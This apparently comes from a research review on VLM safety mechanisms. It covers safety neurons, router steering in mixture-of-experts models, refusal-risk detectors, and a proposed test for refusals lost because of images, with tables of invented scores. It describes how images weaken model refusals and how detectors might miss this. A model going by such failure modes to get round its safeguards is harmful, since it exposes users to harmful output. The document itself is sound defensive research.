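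An intervention that works on one set of inputs may not work on others. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* first used probes to find neurons that predict refusal. It then set each candidate to its average value on safe inputs and compared the drop in refusal with the effect of changing 300 control neurons. For harmful images, this confirmed one neuron in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Switching it off lowered refusal by 40 percentage points on held-out images from the same collection but had no effect on a different benchmark. Across the eight models with such neurons, refusal on the second benchmark changed by at most 6.3 points. The study suggests that these neurons respond to surface features of the first collection.

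The study's labels may have contributed to this. Its probes compared harmful inputs that the model refused with safe inputs that it answered, and the researchers discarded the rest. They chose these labels to capture the model's behaviour instead of the input's content, but behaviour and content still coincide in the remaining data. Comparing harmful inputs that the model refused with harmful inputs that it answered would separate the two.

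### Predicting risk without controlling it

Yang and colleagues compared prediction and control in two mixture-of-experts models. They identified experts associated with refusing unsafe inputs and increased their router logits:

*r*′ = *r* + *αp*

Here *r* is the list of router logits in one layer, *p* marks the chosen experts and *α* is the strength of the change. At the highest strength, the average error on HoliSafe fell by only 1.5 percentage points on Qwen3-VL and 0.3 on Kimi-VL, whereas the detector removed most of the errors on both models. An expert's steering score was also almost uncorrelated with the size of its weight in the detector, and the experts chosen for steering had only a small share of the total weight.

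This doesn't refute the detector. The system gives a fixed refusal when the detector flags an input, so the detector only has to predict risk, not affect how the model decides. The weights are also a poor guide to which experts carry information. If two router logits always have the same value, a probe with weights of 2 and 0 gives the same scores as one with weights of 0 and 2. There seems to be a lot of such redundancy, since a detector using 64 random experts per layer missed about as many unsafe inputs as one using all the experts, and refused 6.2% of safe requests compared with 5.5%.

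The detector's success also does not show that the signals it uses cause the model to refuse or comply. Its labels describe whether inputs are unsafe, so it may have learned features of the content that do not affect the model's decision. The steering experts were instead chosen for their link to refusal, so some mismatch is to be expected.

Routing may still affect safety even though steering had a weak effect, because the method changed only a few experts and others may have compensated. On another benchmark, MISHard, steering lowered attack success on Qwen3-VL from 57.0% to 42.5%. The researchers could test whether routing affects refusal by changing the router logits along the direction that the detector uses, then comparing the effect with that of random changes of the same size.

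### A test for refusal lost because of an image

The design below illustrates how a developer could test whether a detector recognises when a model fails to refuse because of an image. It pairs the same request with harmful and harmless content, presenting each item once as an image and once as a caption. For example, the request "Explain how to do this" might accompany a picture or a description of either drug production or cake decorating.

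Liu and colleagues compared images and captions in a similar way, but only for malicious requests. Detecting a general shift in scores also requires harmless items. The captions must contain the relevant details, too. To check this, the developer can ask the model factual questions about both versions, then drop the items it gets wrong.

The model then answers every input several times without the detector, and a judge records which answers are harmful. One answer per input is not enough. If a model refuses an item half the time, whether the item is given as a caption or an image, a single pair of answers has a 25% chance of showing a refusal for the caption and a harmful answer for the image, even though the image made no difference.

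The next table gives invented scores for harmful items. The second column shows the pattern that supports the claim, and the others show patterns that support rival explanations.

| Input and outcome | Refusal lost because of the image | Harmful topic | Harmful picture | Any harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image answered, caption refused | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Image refused, caption refused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
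| Image answered, caption answered | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Caption alone, refused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first row is the same in every column, so a detector that catches the failures could fit any of the explanations. The second row shows whether the detector responds to the loss of refusal or only to harmful pictures. The third row is the hardest test, because the model gives a harmful answer but would have given one without the image too. A detector that assigns high scores to these inputs may still be useful for blocking harmful answers, but it does not track this particular failure.

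Harmless inputs can test the other explanations one at a time. All the inputs below should score low, and the scores are again invented.

| Harmless input | Rival explanation | Score if the claim is right | Score if the rival is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum photograph of a weapon with a question about its age | Topic | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Cake picture with a command worded like the harmful ones | Wording | 0.1 | 0.9 |
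| Cake caption in a long template | Template length | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Harmless picture from the source of the harmful ones | Source dataset | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Cake caption with a blank image | Presence of an image | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Real scores would be less clear-cut, and a detector might respond to several of these features at once. Length matters particularly because an image adds many tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared images with neutral text of the same length in 15 settings where a blank image clearly changed refusal. In 11 of them, the text had much less effect or the opposite effect. In the other four, the text changed refusal about as much as the image or more, so length could explain both the failure and the score.

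The presence of an image may also cause the failure. In that case, adding a blank image to a harmful caption would make the model answer the caption. Even then, the detector should not flag every image, since most images accompany harmless requests.

Two versions of the same model can provide a further check. A blank image roughly halved refusals of harmful requests in the "Clean" version of LLaVA-1.5, but raised them from 87.2% to 95.4% in the "Mixed" version. The inputs to both versions have the same topic, wording, length, source and image. A developer could build a detector for each version by the same method and compare their scores on these inputs. If the scores are similar, the detectors are responding to the inputs and not to the loss of refusal.

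The test needs a model that fails often enough. In the safety-neuron study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of 472 direct harmful requests as text and 76.9% with a harmful image, a net loss of about 65 refusals. With 65 lost refusals and about 360 that remained, a detector guessing at random would usually have an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58, so a good detector should be easy to distinguish from chance. Gemma-4-31B refused more of the same requests with a harmful image (99.5%, up from 94.5%). It would provide almost no examples of the failure, so low detector scores on all its inputs would be weak evidence that the detector works.
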